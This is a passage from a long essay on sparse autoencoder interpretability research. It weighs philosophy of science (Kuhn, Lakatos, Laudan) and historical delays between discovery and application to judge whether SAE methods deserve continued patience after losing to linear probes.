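- The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Better training might fix this.
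- The SAEs may represent misleading patterns in the training data as well as they represent the real signal. Removing the misleading features would then help.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested the last of these causes on three of their own tasks by having a language model rank features by relevance and then dropping the least relevant ones. On two tasks this raised the score on changed inputs by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the original drop. The main problem was the relevant features, not the misleading ones, because the relevant features themselves failed on the new inputs, as the "living room" feature did in French. Smith and colleagues guess that several of the causes combined in their own test. A loss with so many plausible explanations should have a likelihood ratio well below the 2.38 of the clean example.

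### Kuhn and the missing paradigm

Assigning these probabilities requires judging what an immature science should be able to do. Philosophers of science have argued about this at length, and much of the argument took place in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970). In the opening paper, the historian Thomas Kuhn describes "normal science", in which researchers take the current theory for granted and use it to solve puzzles. When someone fails to solve one, colleagues blame the researcher, not the theory. This changes only in a crisis, for instance when the best people in the field fail repeatedly.

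Counting a lost test against a research programme requires researchers to agree on what counts as a solution. Interpretability researchers do not agree on this. Leo Gao wants stricter tests of whether an explanation matches the network, while Google DeepMind's team wants results on tasks. In Kuhn's terms, the field has no paradigm. Researchers therefore cannot agree that losing to a linear probe is a failure, because they disagree about whether beating linear probes is the goal.

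A field without a paradigm may be young, or it may remain without one indefinitely, so the lack of a paradigm is limited reassurance. Kuhn says that debate over fundamentals has been the normal condition of philosophy, and of much of social science, since antiquity. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he also writes that a paradigm gains its status by doing better than its competitors on a few problems that people in the field consider urgent. A future paradigm for interpretability would therefore have to outperform its competitors on some of the field's urgent problems.

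Kuhn's best-known example of a theory that deserved patience is the system of Copernicus, which put the Sun at the centre in 1543. It did not directly improve the calendar, and it was no more accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, so an astronomer who compared the two on planetary positions would have had no reason to switch. Kuhn concluded that people who adopt a new paradigm early often do so despite the evidence from problems solved so far, on faith that it will solve more later.

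The comparison with SAEs is loose, though. Copernicus and Ptolemy offered rival explanations of the same motions, whereas a linear probe does not explain a network, so losing to one leaves open whether a better explanation exists. Copernicus also roughly matched his rival, while SAEs mostly lost. Most importantly, his system had consequences that no table of positions would have tested. It implied that Venus should show phases like the Moon's, which telescopes revealed more than sixty years after his death. Anyone who compares interpretability to early Copernican astronomy should be able to name a similar prediction that current benchmarks do not test.

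### Lakatos and the hard core

The philosopher Imre Lakatos made this demand the centre of his theory. He thought we should judge a whole research programme, a series of theories with shared core assumptions. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos, 1973), he distinguishes a programme's hard core, which its members refuse to give up, from a protective belt of other assumptions, which they adjust when something goes wrong. If a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian keeps the law of gravitation and checks for errors caused by the atmosphere, or supposes that an unseen planet is pulling on it.

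Whether a loss counts against the whole programme therefore depends on what belongs to its hard core. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose a candidate, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. This is the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms by which neural networks generalise, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed if the conjecture is false. They note that SAEs rest on a more specific idea of what features are like, which they do not commit to. On this view, the idea that activations are sparse sums of feature directions belongs to the protective belt, and the field could survive without it.

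For SAE research, however, the same idea is the hard core, so the losses can be fairly serious evidence against SAEs and weak evidence against the wider aim of explaining networks. This fits the advice in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* to judge claims one at a time and not to dismiss whole areas. The risk is that if researchers can assign every failed method to the belt, no failure will ever count against the core.

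Lakatos's safeguard is to judge a programme by how it changes. A progressive programme predicts novel facts, which nobody had expected or which rival theories had ruled out, and at least some of these predictions come true. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return, and it came back on schedule after both men had died. In a degenerating programme, researchers add new theories only to accommodate facts already known. Failures alone don't show which kind a programme is, because every programme has many of them at every stage. *Science as Successful Prediction*, an extract from his 1970 essay, states the condition for progress more formally. A new theory must predict more than its predecessor did, and observation must confirm some of the extra predictions.

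Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, added in 1973 that a fact can be novel for a theory even if people already knew it, as long as nobody used it to build the theory. By that rule, a research programme gets no credit for correcting a known fault with a fix designed for that fault, but it does get credit for any other improvement that follows from the fix.

### Did the repairs to SAEs predict anything?

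Researchers repaired SAEs repeatedly between 2023 and 2025, so there is a record to check. One early fault was shrinkage, which comes from the penalty on the strength of active features. Suppose an activation vector is exactly 2 times a feature's direction, and the penalty constant λ is 0.2. For a feature strength f, the loss is

(2 − f)² + 0.2f

This is lowest at f = 1.9, so training makes the SAE underestimate the feature. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) used a gated SAE, in which one part detects whether a feature is present and another estimates how strong it is. The penalty applies only to the first part.

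Gated SAEs removed the shrinkage and needed half as many active features for a similar quality of reconstruction. Fixing the shrinkage does not count in the programme's favour under Zahar's rule, but the diagnosis also implied that if the penalty had pushed the SAE towards slightly wrong directions, scaling the strengths back up would not be enough. Experiments confirmed that it was not enough. This is a small piece of new knowledge about how to train SAEs, not about how language models work.

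The gated features were also not clearly easier to understand. Raters scored 342 features from the old and new designs 0, 1 or 2 for whether they made sense, mostly without knowing which design each came from. The gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In June 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI dropped the penalty. Their TopK design keeps the K strongest features for each input and sets the others to zero, which also avoids shrinkage. JumpReLU SAEs, which Google DeepMind introduced a month later, learn a separate threshold for each feature. Smith and colleagues found that both designs produced features that were active on a large share of all tokens and often made no sense. The JumpReLU penalty depended only on the average number of active features, so a few features that were active nearly all the time could incur the same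 penalty as many rare ones. The team added another penalty that grew with the square of a feature's frequency. It removed most of these features while making reconstruction slightly worse, and left the features as understandable as before or slightly more so.

This is close to Lakatos's picture of degeneration, in which each change deals with the last problem. A critic could add that the measure of success was partly uninformative. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active feature, and researchers would still learn nothing from it. In defence of this work, engineers normally fix faults one by one. But Lakatos required every change in a research programme to predict something new, even if those predictions were confirmed only occasionally.

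### Matryoshka SAEs

The best case for progress is the Matryoshka SAE, which addresses a problem called absorption. Suppose a model represents the name "Lily" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for female names in general and one for Lily. An SAE could use both features with strength 1, for a total strength of 2. But it could instead learn a single Lily feature that points along the sum and use it with strength √2, about 1.41. The reconstruction is identical and the penalty on total strength is lower, so training favours the single feature. The "female names" feature then detects every female name except Lily.

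Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed what the SAE has to reconstruct. They put the features in a fixed order and minimised

Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features alone. On Gemma 2 2B, m took the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 features have to do a decent job without any help from the later ones. If "female names" is among them and "Lily" is not, the general feature must be active on Lily too.

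The repair worked, giving an absorption rate of 0.05 with about 40 active features per token, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, a close relative of TopK. As Bussmann and colleagues expected, the reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%. Training took about 50% longer.

In earlier designs, adding features often made an SAE worse at practical tasks. If Bussmann and colleagues' diagnosis was right, this happened because a larger set gave the SAE more ways to use fewer active features by splitting and absorbing concepts, and nested training should stop the decline. They trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features. On almost every measure, the Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady with size, while the other designs often got worse.

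Matryoshka features also did better at separating concepts. In one test, researchers train a classifier to recognise professions from data in which profession and gender are correlated, so that it learns to rely on gender. They then delete a few features related to gender and measure how well the classifier recognises professions. The classifier recovered considerably better with Matryoshka features than with any of the others. By Zahar's rule, this is a fair candidate for a confirmed novel prediction, since the features' training never involved such a task.

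Karvonen and colleagues report the same pattern across more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of sparsity, despite looking worse on the traditional ones. This does not independently confirm the result from Bussmann and colleagues, because the two papers share authors and a benchmark. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) is a better check. Its designers generated artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they knew which features an SAE should recover. Matryoshka SAEs recovered those features best, again despite reconstructing the activations poorly.

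The confirmed predictions still fall short of Lakatos's standard. Artificial data contain true features because someone put them there, and the dispute is about whether real networks contain them too. The predictions were that one kind of SAE would beat another, which reveals nothing surprising about a language model, and their success did not carry over to the tests that SAEs had been losing. Kantamneni and colleagues included a Matryoshka SAE among their eight designs and found no significant trend towards better probing. At the end of 2025, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still concluded that SAEs needed better designs and training objectives before they could reliably find stable features at scale.

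### Transcoders and an unexpected finding

Transcoders, which Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda applied to language models in 2024, change what is being studied more than they repair SAEs. An SAE reconstructs the activations at one point in a network, whereas a transcoder uses a few features at a time to predict a layer's output from its input. Its features therefore describe steps in a computation, which lets researchers trace how one feature affects another. Smith and colleagues doubt that transcoders will transform the field any more than SAEs have.

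However, they did help to produce a surprising result in 2025, when researchers at Anthropic used a version that spans several layers to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. The researchers had expected to show that the model did not plan ahead, but they found that it often represented candidate rhymes internally before it began the second line. When they suppressed one of these, the model wrote a line that ended in a different rhyme.

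The finding about rhymes was unexpected and concerned the network itself, but it does not clearly count as a novel fact in Lakatos's sense. Nothing in the theory of features implied it, and a model that chose its rhymes at the last moment would have fitted the theory just as well. The return of Halley's comet tested Newton's theory in a way that the couplets did not test SAE research. The finding resembles what astronomers got from the telescope, which showed them things they had no theory about. Perhaps the telescope is the fairer comparison for SAEs and transcoders in general. An instrument does not need to predict anything, but its users need some way to check that what they see through it is there.

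Only one bold prediction about practical use in the record came from the theory. It was that features would help on unfamiliar inputs, and it mostly failed. The theory's best success came earlier. Superposition implied that networks contain features with no neuron of their own, and Bricken and colleagues then found one for Arabic script. On balance, SAE research looks progressive at its start and mixed since then, with Matryoshka SAEs as the main sign of recent progress.

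### How long is long enough?

Lakatos would not have ended the programme because of these results. He said in his talk that new programmes deserve lenient treatment and may need decades to get going. He also thought that criticism succeeds only when there is a better theory to replace the old one, and linear probes are not a theory of neural networks.

Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend, who also wrote for the 1970 volume, pointed out that a programme that looks as if it is degenerating may be about to enter a long period of success. Without a time limit, no one ever has to give up a programme under Lakatos's standard. Any limit would be arbitrary, because someone with good reason to wait ten years can always ask why not eleven. Lakatos accepted that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as its poor record is public, although he added in 1971 that journals and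 funders may turn such a scientist away. Feyerabend thought this left no rule at all, and dedicated his book *Against Method* to Lakatos as a "fellow-anarchist".

The objection applies directly to SAEs. Smith and colleagues say it is extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones. Absorption is a good example. Some researchers thought it was a fundamental barrier until a fairly simple change in training nearly removed it, and they could not have known from the time elapsed when to stop trying.

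One way around Feyerabend's problem is to name a condition in advance instead of a date. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), a post in favour of studying tiny parts of networks in great detail, did this. Its author would reconsider this approach if researchers had explained many small circuits but the work was not getting easier and they were not learning anything general. Even then, the author suggested working on methods for larger networks, not abandoning interpretability. Still, such a condition can be met, and it depends on whether progress is speeding up or stalling, whatever the total so far.

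The American philosopher Larry Laudan built a theory on that idea in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He separates accepting a theory from pursuing it. Scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most important problems with the fewest difficulties. But they can rationally work on a theory that has solved much less if it is currently solving problems faster than its rivals. This would explain, without appealing to faith, why some capable astronomers worked on Copernicus's system before it had achieved much.

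By Laudan's standard, the answer for SAEs depends on which problems matter. Reconstruction improved quickly, and absorption fell by about 90% in a single step. Steering also improved quickly, although prompting stayed well ahead. Probing showed no significant progress over fourteen months of new designs. Given these rates, a researcher could reasonably continue with SAEs if they want a map of a network's concepts, or stop if they need a detector.

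Laudan's distinction also explains how Smith and colleagues could give SAE research a lower priority after the run of negative results without declaring SAEs useless. They no longer expected SAEs to transform the field any time soon and thought SAEs might never do so. But they encouraged others to work on known faults and said they might return to the research if someone made significant progress on the main ones.

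## Do long delays between discovery and use in other sciences justify patience?

Philosophers of science have not agreed on how long to wait for a research programme to produce results. History may be a better guide, since some discoveries had no major use until decades later. Defenders of basic research often cite these cases, and several teams have tried to measure how common they are.

### The case for useless knowledge

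Abraham Flexner, the founding director of the Institute for Advanced Study, made the classic argument for patience in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939). He recalls asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, who was the most useful worker in science. Eastman named Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner replied that Marconi's share in radio was practically negligible. Marconi had added a receiving device that was soon obsolete, after James Clerk Maxwell worked out the theory in 1865 and Heinrich Hertz detected the waves in 1887 and 1888, both without caring whether the waves had a use.

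Flexner thought that most of the great useful discoveries were made by people who wanted to satisfy their curiosity. If a funder had asked Maxwell what his equations were for, he would have had no answer, and a funder who insisted on one might have delayed radio by decades. Flexner admitted that a good deal of research leads nowhere and that the waste "looks prodigious". But he thought that all the waste in developing bacteriology was trivial next to the value of what Louis Pasteur, Robert Koch and Paul Ehrlich discovered.

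He thought, though, that a new scientific fact, like a poem, didn't have to be useful to be worth discovering. Most of the interpretability researchers in this dispute can't rely on that defence, because they justify their work by what it will do for AI safety.

Richard Ngo applied the argument to AI safety research in December 2025, in a comment on Google DeepMind's post. He argued that it is hard to state a theory of change (an account of how work will lead to a desired result) in advance. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world, then trying to do so before they had a theory, and finally considering only plans that might work within ten years. In his view, this sort of planning steers people away from important discoveries. His main targets were other parts of AI safety, and he called pragmatic interpretability significantly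 more principled than those. Someone replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more modest steps.

### Heavy tails

The DeepMind team anticipated and answered this objection in the post. Basic science may have heavier tails, meaning that a few rare projects account for most of its value. Suppose 100 practical projects each produce a benefit of 1, while 99 out of 100 basic projects produce nothing and the last produces 300. The basic projects are worth three times as much on average, but someone who picked ten of them at random would have a 90% chance of picking only failures.

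The DeepMind team wrote that this might well be true of interpretability. Its members disagreed about how much weight to give it, but agreed that some of the field should do research driven purely by curiosity. Their reply was about what the next researcher should do. They think basic science already attracts more people than its value justifies, because many researchers enjoy it most. If fifty teams are already looking for the one project worth 300, another team adds little. The team admitted that it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded.

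They also pointed out that knowing which ideas are great is harder than persevering with them. Their rule is to explore freely for about two weeks and then check for signs of progress, allowing longer for slow work such as designing new kinds of network. This seems a fair answer to the argument from heavy tails, which is a reason to try many ideas but gives little reason to stay with one, such as SAEs, after several years.

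### Twenty weapons and five inventions

In the 1960s, two parts of the US government tried to measure how much basic research contributes to technology, and they reached opposite conclusions. The Department of Defense's *Project Hindsight* (1969) examined 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including missiles, a torpedo, a transport aircraft and a night-vision scope. Teams of engineers and scientists compared each one with its predecessor and traced what was new back to the research behind it. They found 710 "events", all after 1945, each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it.

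Only 9% of the events were science, and the rest were technology. Undirected science, meant to extend knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem, accounted for 0.3% of the events, or about two. Basic research directed at a specific problem took about nine years to be used in a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the basic research in the United States, commissioned its own study, TRACES. According to *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* (2019), it covered five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (a material in early computer memories) and matrix isolation, a chemical technique. The researchers traced events back as far as the 1850s. For ferrites, they began with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ended with the first commercial computers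 in the early 1950s. About 70% of the events were "non-mission" research, done without a practical goal, and this kind of research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

Hindsight looked back only about 20 years, which would have hidden a lot of basic research, but that can't account for a figure as low as 0.3% or fully explain the disagreement with TRACES. Figures from TRACES allow a rough check. About 70 of every 100 events were non-mission, and according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 70% of those had already happened 20 years before the innovation. That leaves 21 non-mission events in the last 20 years. Even if all 30 of the other events fell in the same period, non-mission research would still make up 21 of 51 events, or 41%.

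Other differences must explain the rest. Hindsight compared each weapon with an earlier version, so its teams ignored any science that both versions used. They also used a narrow definition of undirected research. Most of the weapons were upgrades, whereas the TRACES researchers chose five major inventions, the cases most likely to have a long scientific history.

Both sponsors had an interest in the result. In a draft it circulated in 1966, the Department of Defense stated that recent undirected research had contributed very little to the weapons studied. The department softened the wording after the National Science Foundation and the White House science office raised concerns, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. Lane (2023) accuses the foundation of using very unscientific studies to discredit Hindsight. Some evidence supports him. Hindsight's events became rarer towards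 the start of the period it covered, whereas a large hidden stock of older science should have made them more common.

Even so, Hindsight counted every event equally, so it could not measure how much more a few events mattered than the rest. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine cites the transistor, one of Hindsight's few events from basic science, as the main example of this bias. A count like this shows where most improvements came from, but Flexner and Ngo were arguing about the rare ones that matter most.

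The nine-year figure may be the most relevant to interpretability. Much of the field is basic research aimed at a specific problem, the safety of AI systems, so it is closer to Hindsight's directed research than to Maxwell's. Researchers began applying SAEs to language models in 2023, so a nine-year delay would put practical uses around 2032.

### Counting backwards from the cures

Medicine has better data, although the most influential study again worked backward from successes. In 1976 the American physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps looked for the research that had made possible the ten most important advances in heart and lung medicine of the previous 30 years. With the help of consultants they examined 4,000 articles and judged about 2,500 of them essential, according to Speaking of Research's *In defense of “The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”* (2010).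 From these they selected a smaller set of key articles, of which they classified 62% as basic research and found that 41% had no clinical aim at the time. Funders in several countries have cited these figures to argue for more money for basic research.

Jonathan Grant of the research institute RAND and his colleagues tried to repeat the study but found its method too ambiguous to follow, according to Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003). With a revised method, they classified only 2% to 21% of the research as basic. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, a critique of animal experiments, quotes their verdict that the original was "not repeatable, reliable, or valid". Both the critique and the 2010 defence take sides in a dispute about animal research, but the figures come from Grant's team.

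Comroe and Dripps started from successes and asked how many of the papers behind them were basic research. Someone deciding whether to be patient needs to know what share of basic research leads to a success, which even a perfect version of their study wouldn't have measured. If every paper behind a major treatment were basic research, their figure would be 100% even if 99 out of 100 basic findings led nowhere, because a study that starts from treatments leaves out those 99. This survivorship bias also affects TRACES and Flexner's essay.

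### Following promises forward

A forward study avoids the problem by choosing the findings first and then tracking what becomes of them. In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003) searched the 1979 to 1983 issues of six leading science journals for papers that clearly promised a new treatment or means of prevention. They found 101 and checked what had happened to each by October 2002.

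| What happened to the finding | Findings | Licensed for clinical use by 2002 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All promising papers | 101 | 5 | 5% |
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 5 | 19% |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 | 5 | 26% |
| No published randomised trial | 74 | 0 | 0% |

Only one of the five came into wide use. The papers were the most promising ones in the best journals, so the rate for ordinary basic research is presumably lower.

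The table shows how much a successful test can matter before a finding has any practical use. Five findings reached licensed use and 96 did not, so the starting odds were 5 to 96. All five successes had a favourable trial, but so did 14 of the 96 failures, or 14.6%. A favourable trial therefore multiplies the odds by 1/0.146, or about 6.9, which gives 5 to 14, a 26% chance. Findings that nobody had tested in humans within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to be tested later, so time alone lowered the odds.

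The same base rate would change the calculations about SAEs. The earlier example started from even odds that a method was a dead end or merely immature, and one ordinary loss barely changed those odds. If we start instead from a 5% chance that a method will ever be useful, the same loss lowers that chance to about 4%. Nearly all of the pessimism then comes from the starting estimate rather than the benchmark. Someone who is pessimistic about SAEs because most promising ideas fail should have been almost as pessimistic in 2023.

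But a field of research has better odds than any single finding, because it produces many. If 20 independent findings each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. The base rate therefore gives little reason to expect much from SAEs in particular, though it is a much weaker reason to give up on explaining neural networks, as long as researchers keep trying different methods. It is also a reason to drop methods that fail their intermediate tests.

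Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues followed the papers for only about 20 years, and some successes may have come later, which favours patience. Their second study, published in 2008 and described in Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*, took 32 treatments claimed to be effective in very highly cited papers between 1990 and 2004 and traced each back to the first publication or patent. The median delay was 24 years, and the middle half of the delays ran from 14 to 44 years. If the 101 promises had similar delays, a follow-up of about 20 years would have caught somewhat less than half of the eventual successes. The true success rate might then be 10% or a little more, which would still mean that about nine in ten failed.

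The 24-year median is itself retrospective, since it covers only treatments that came into use. The 101 promises have no median delay, because most of them never did. Lag figures are also hard to compare. *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on delays in medical research and found that few measured the same thing between the same two points.

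The 2008 study also found that the median delay was 44 years for treatments that later research contradicted or found less beneficial, compared with about 17 years for treatments that held up. Vitamin E, for example, had been available for decades before non-randomized studies reported implausibly large benefits. A long delay doesn't cause a treatment to fail, but it is a reason to be a little more suspicious when an old idea suddenly seems useful.

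Ioannidis's 2004 commentary on the results, *Materializing research promises*, gives two explanations for why so few promises came true. One is that clinical researchers and companies failed to pick up good discoveries. Industry involvement was the strongest predictor of whether a finding reached a trial, and findings with an industry author got there about eight times as fast. The other is that the basic science was immature and researchers made claims it could not support, for example by tracing complicated diseases to one or a few biological pathways. Researchers in an immature science can make real discoveries and still be wrong about their uses. This second explanation closely resembles a worry about SAEs, which assume that a network's activations are simple sums of features.

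### What the famous cases passed while they waited

The successful cases have something in common besides a long wait. Most had passed demanding tests long before anyone found a use for them.

Radio is a good example. Maxwell's theory implied that electromagnetic waves should exist, but nobody produced and detected them for more than 20 years, until Hertz did. His experiment was an intrinsic test that the theory could have failed. Most of the delay in Flexner's favourite story came before the theory passed this test. Practical use came fairly quickly afterwards, with Marconi's work following within about a decade.

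The delay was longer for general relativity. Its best-known everyday use is in satellite positioning, which depends on correcting the satellites' clocks for effects the theory predicts. The first GPS satellites were launched about 60 years after Einstein published the theory. But physicists had evidence for it long before then. In 1915 Einstein used it to explain a small known discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, and in 1919 astronomers observing an eclipse measured the bending of starlight that he had predicted.

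Mathematics is different again, because a correct proof stays correct however long people take to find a use for the theorem. Flexner's examples include geometry that Carl Friedrich Gauss developed but didn't publish, which Flexner considered essential to relativity. Number theory, which modern encryption uses, is a similar case. By contrast, researchers can't prove that an SAE feature is one of the network's own units, and Gao concedes that every technique fails the strictest form of the tests they do have.

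One of Flexner's cases did go largely untested for years. In 1924 and 1925 Einstein described how an ideal gas would behave close to absolute zero. Other physicists mostly ignored this, because all known gases turn to liquid before they get that cold. About 15 years later the physicist Fritz London used the same mathematics to explain why liquid helium flows so easily at very low temperatures. This is the best example here of an untested idea that later proved valuable. But in the meantime the papers sat in the library, and nobody had to pay a team to keep working on them. Patience with SAEs could likewise mean keeping the papers and code available, which is very cheap, but Einstein's example doesn't justify paying dozens of researchers to go on improving them.

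The closest parallel may be the history of neural networks. Banks used them to read cheques in the 1990s, but for much of the following decade simpler methods matched or beat them on many standard tasks. In 2012 a neural network won ImageNet, the main image-recognition contest, with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Neural networks had improved because of much larger datasets and faster chips. A researcher who gave up on them in 2005 because of the benchmarks would have made a mistake, and giving up on ambitious interpretability research today for the same reason may also be a mistake.

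The comparison with neural networks also counts against patience in some ways. Neural networks had practical uses before their decline, and when they improved, the benchmarks they had been losing showed it immediately. Researchers also made this progress without first understanding intelligence. In the discussion under the DeepMind post, Ngo himself described the rise of deep learning as the field putting the attempt to understand cognition on hold to optimise scores that are easier to measure. If he is right, the technology that interpretability researchers study is among the great successes of work judged by performance on tasks. The methods that lost in the same years and never recovered are less well known, and there may well be more of them.

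Sometimes the practical problem comes first. Engineers built working steam engines long before anyone understood them, and the attempt to understand them led to thermodynamics. Flexner acknowledged this pattern too, describing how Pasteur took on problems in wine and beer production and drew general scientific conclusions from them. These cases suggest that an interpretability team working on a concrete safety problem may still make basic discoveries.

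### Sound but too late

Even if the optimists are right that networks can be explained in full, the explanation might arrive after the decisions it was meant to inform. Flexner didn't have to consider this, since radio would have been just as useful 20 years later, but AI safety has something closer to a deadline. In *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Goodfire's chief executive Eric Ho notes that leaders in the field think artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, might arrive within a few years. He agrees with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that there is "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". Google DeepMind's team also gives short timelines as a reason for its change of direction.

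The chance that a research programme succeeds in time is the chance that it ever works, multiplied by the chance that it works before the deadline if it works at all. Only about a quarter of the successful treatments in the 2008 study took 14 years or less, so at that pace the chance of meeting a five-year deadline must be below 25%. If ambitious interpretability has a 50% chance of eventually succeeding, its chance of succeeding within five years is then below 12.5%, and probably far below. At the nine years Hindsight found for directed research, the typical success would also come too late. When the deadline is this close, long delays in other sciences are a reason to choose something quicker rather than to be patient.

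Interpretability findings can reach use faster than medical ones because a new way of reading activations doesn't need years of trials. Bricken and colleagues published their SAE results in 2023, and Rakuten was using SAE probes to find personal information by 2025. Ho adds that researchers have complete access to a network's internals and can run as many experiments as they can afford, which biologists cannot do with living things. He estimated that there were fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers worldwide, so the field could also grow quickly.

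These are good reasons to expect shorter delays, but they weaken the original defence. If a useful method can go from publication to product in two years, then several years of losses to linear probes and prompting are harder to excuse by pointing to Maxwell. Delays as long as those in medicine would make the losses easier to excuse, but the results would probably come too late. Patience makes the most sense if the work needs more time than it has had but less than the deadline allows, and nobody knows how wide that range is.

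AI itself might shorten the delay between discovery and use. Goodfire was already using automated agents for interpretability research in 2025, and if such agents can do in months what would take people years, delays from the twentieth century are a poor guide. But the same agents could also speed up AI development, which would leave less time for interpretability research. More basic research also makes sense for anyone who expects the first dangerous systems to be very different from today's language models, since methods tuned to current models may not carry over. The DeepMind team accepts this, but expects those systems to be fairly similar to current ones if they arrive soon, and doubts that anyone can easily tell which basic findings would still apply to very different systems.

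## Does understanding drift from reality when no practical task tests it?

Anyone who chooses to be patient with ambitious interpretability needs some way of telling, before a practical use arrives, whether the research is getting anywhere. Physicists had Hertz's experiment long before they had radio. Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks its own field has been short of such tests, and that researchers with no task to succeed or fail at can spend years refining explanations that have little to do with the network. The argument goes roughly like this:

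1. People find explanations of networks convincing whether or not they are true.
2. The field's internal scores can improve without anyone learning more about the network.
3. Only a task that a method can fail brings this to light.

Recent studies strongly support the argument's claims about convincing explanations and internal scores. It is less clear whether the task has to be practical.

### A year of improving scores

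DeepMind's team bases this argument partly on its own experience. It took up SAEs hoping they would provide a readable version of any activation. In the first six months after Bricken and colleagues' paper, the team says, it learned little about whether this hope was realistic. Reconstruction error kept falling, but the team could not say how low it needed to be, or for what purpose. It learned far more from trying SAEs on tasks such as detecting harmful requests, where they lost to other methods. The team now thinks it would have made much faster progress if it had used such tasks from the start.

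This is hindsight, from people who have since changed their approach. But Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, showed how little a good reconstruction can mean. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four SAE designs on them. They measured reconstruction by

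explained variance = 1 − (mean squared error of x̂) / (mean squared distance of x from its average)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always outputs the average scores 0. When all the features were equally common, the BatchTopK design scored about 0.67 but found only 3 of the 3,200 features, even with a fairly lenient definition of a match. TopK found 99.9% of them, so they could be found. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs scored about 0.71, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Comparing the designs by reconstruction alone would have missed this difference.

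Results on artificial data depend on how the data is built. Matryoshka SAEs were among the failures here, but they recovered features best on SynthSAEBench, whose designers arranged many of the features in hierarchies. These results show that reconstruction error can't measure how much of a real network an SAE recovers, as DeepMind's team came to suspect, but they don't measure it either.

### Networks with nothing to find

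In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. A scanner measures many spots, and if researchers test 10,000 of them, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 500 will look active by luck. The team had deliberately left out the correction for these false alarms.

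The fish was a null model, a case with nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should run the same kind of check, which is easier for them than for neuroscientists because they can replace a network's weights with random numbers and repeat the analysis.

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of a picture that matter most to an image classifier, by randomising the classifier's weights. Some maps still looked plausible. A map that traces the outline of a bird looks right to a person even if the network has never learned what a bird is, because the outline is in the picture. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, a language model from Google. The sentences that activate a neuron most strongly can suggest one clear concept,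 but that impression depends on which collection of text the researcher searches.

The problem extends to linear probes, the method that beat SAEs in so many practical tests. In an experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews, using the activations of BERT and of 100 copies with random weights. They then calculated

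p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 7 of the 100 random networks matched the real one, p would be 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Probes on every layer of the real BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. Random layers scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so a probe can presumably still detect words such as "terrible".

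Training made some difference on two other tasks. When the probes identified parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. When they predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the small language model Pythia-160m, the input word embeddings already explained about 45% of the variation. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear in the last few. The network had learned some geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

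This matters to anyone who takes the probe's accuracy as a sign that BERT represents what the reviews mean, but not to someone who only wants a sentiment detector, because the probe works either way.

### SAEs on random networks

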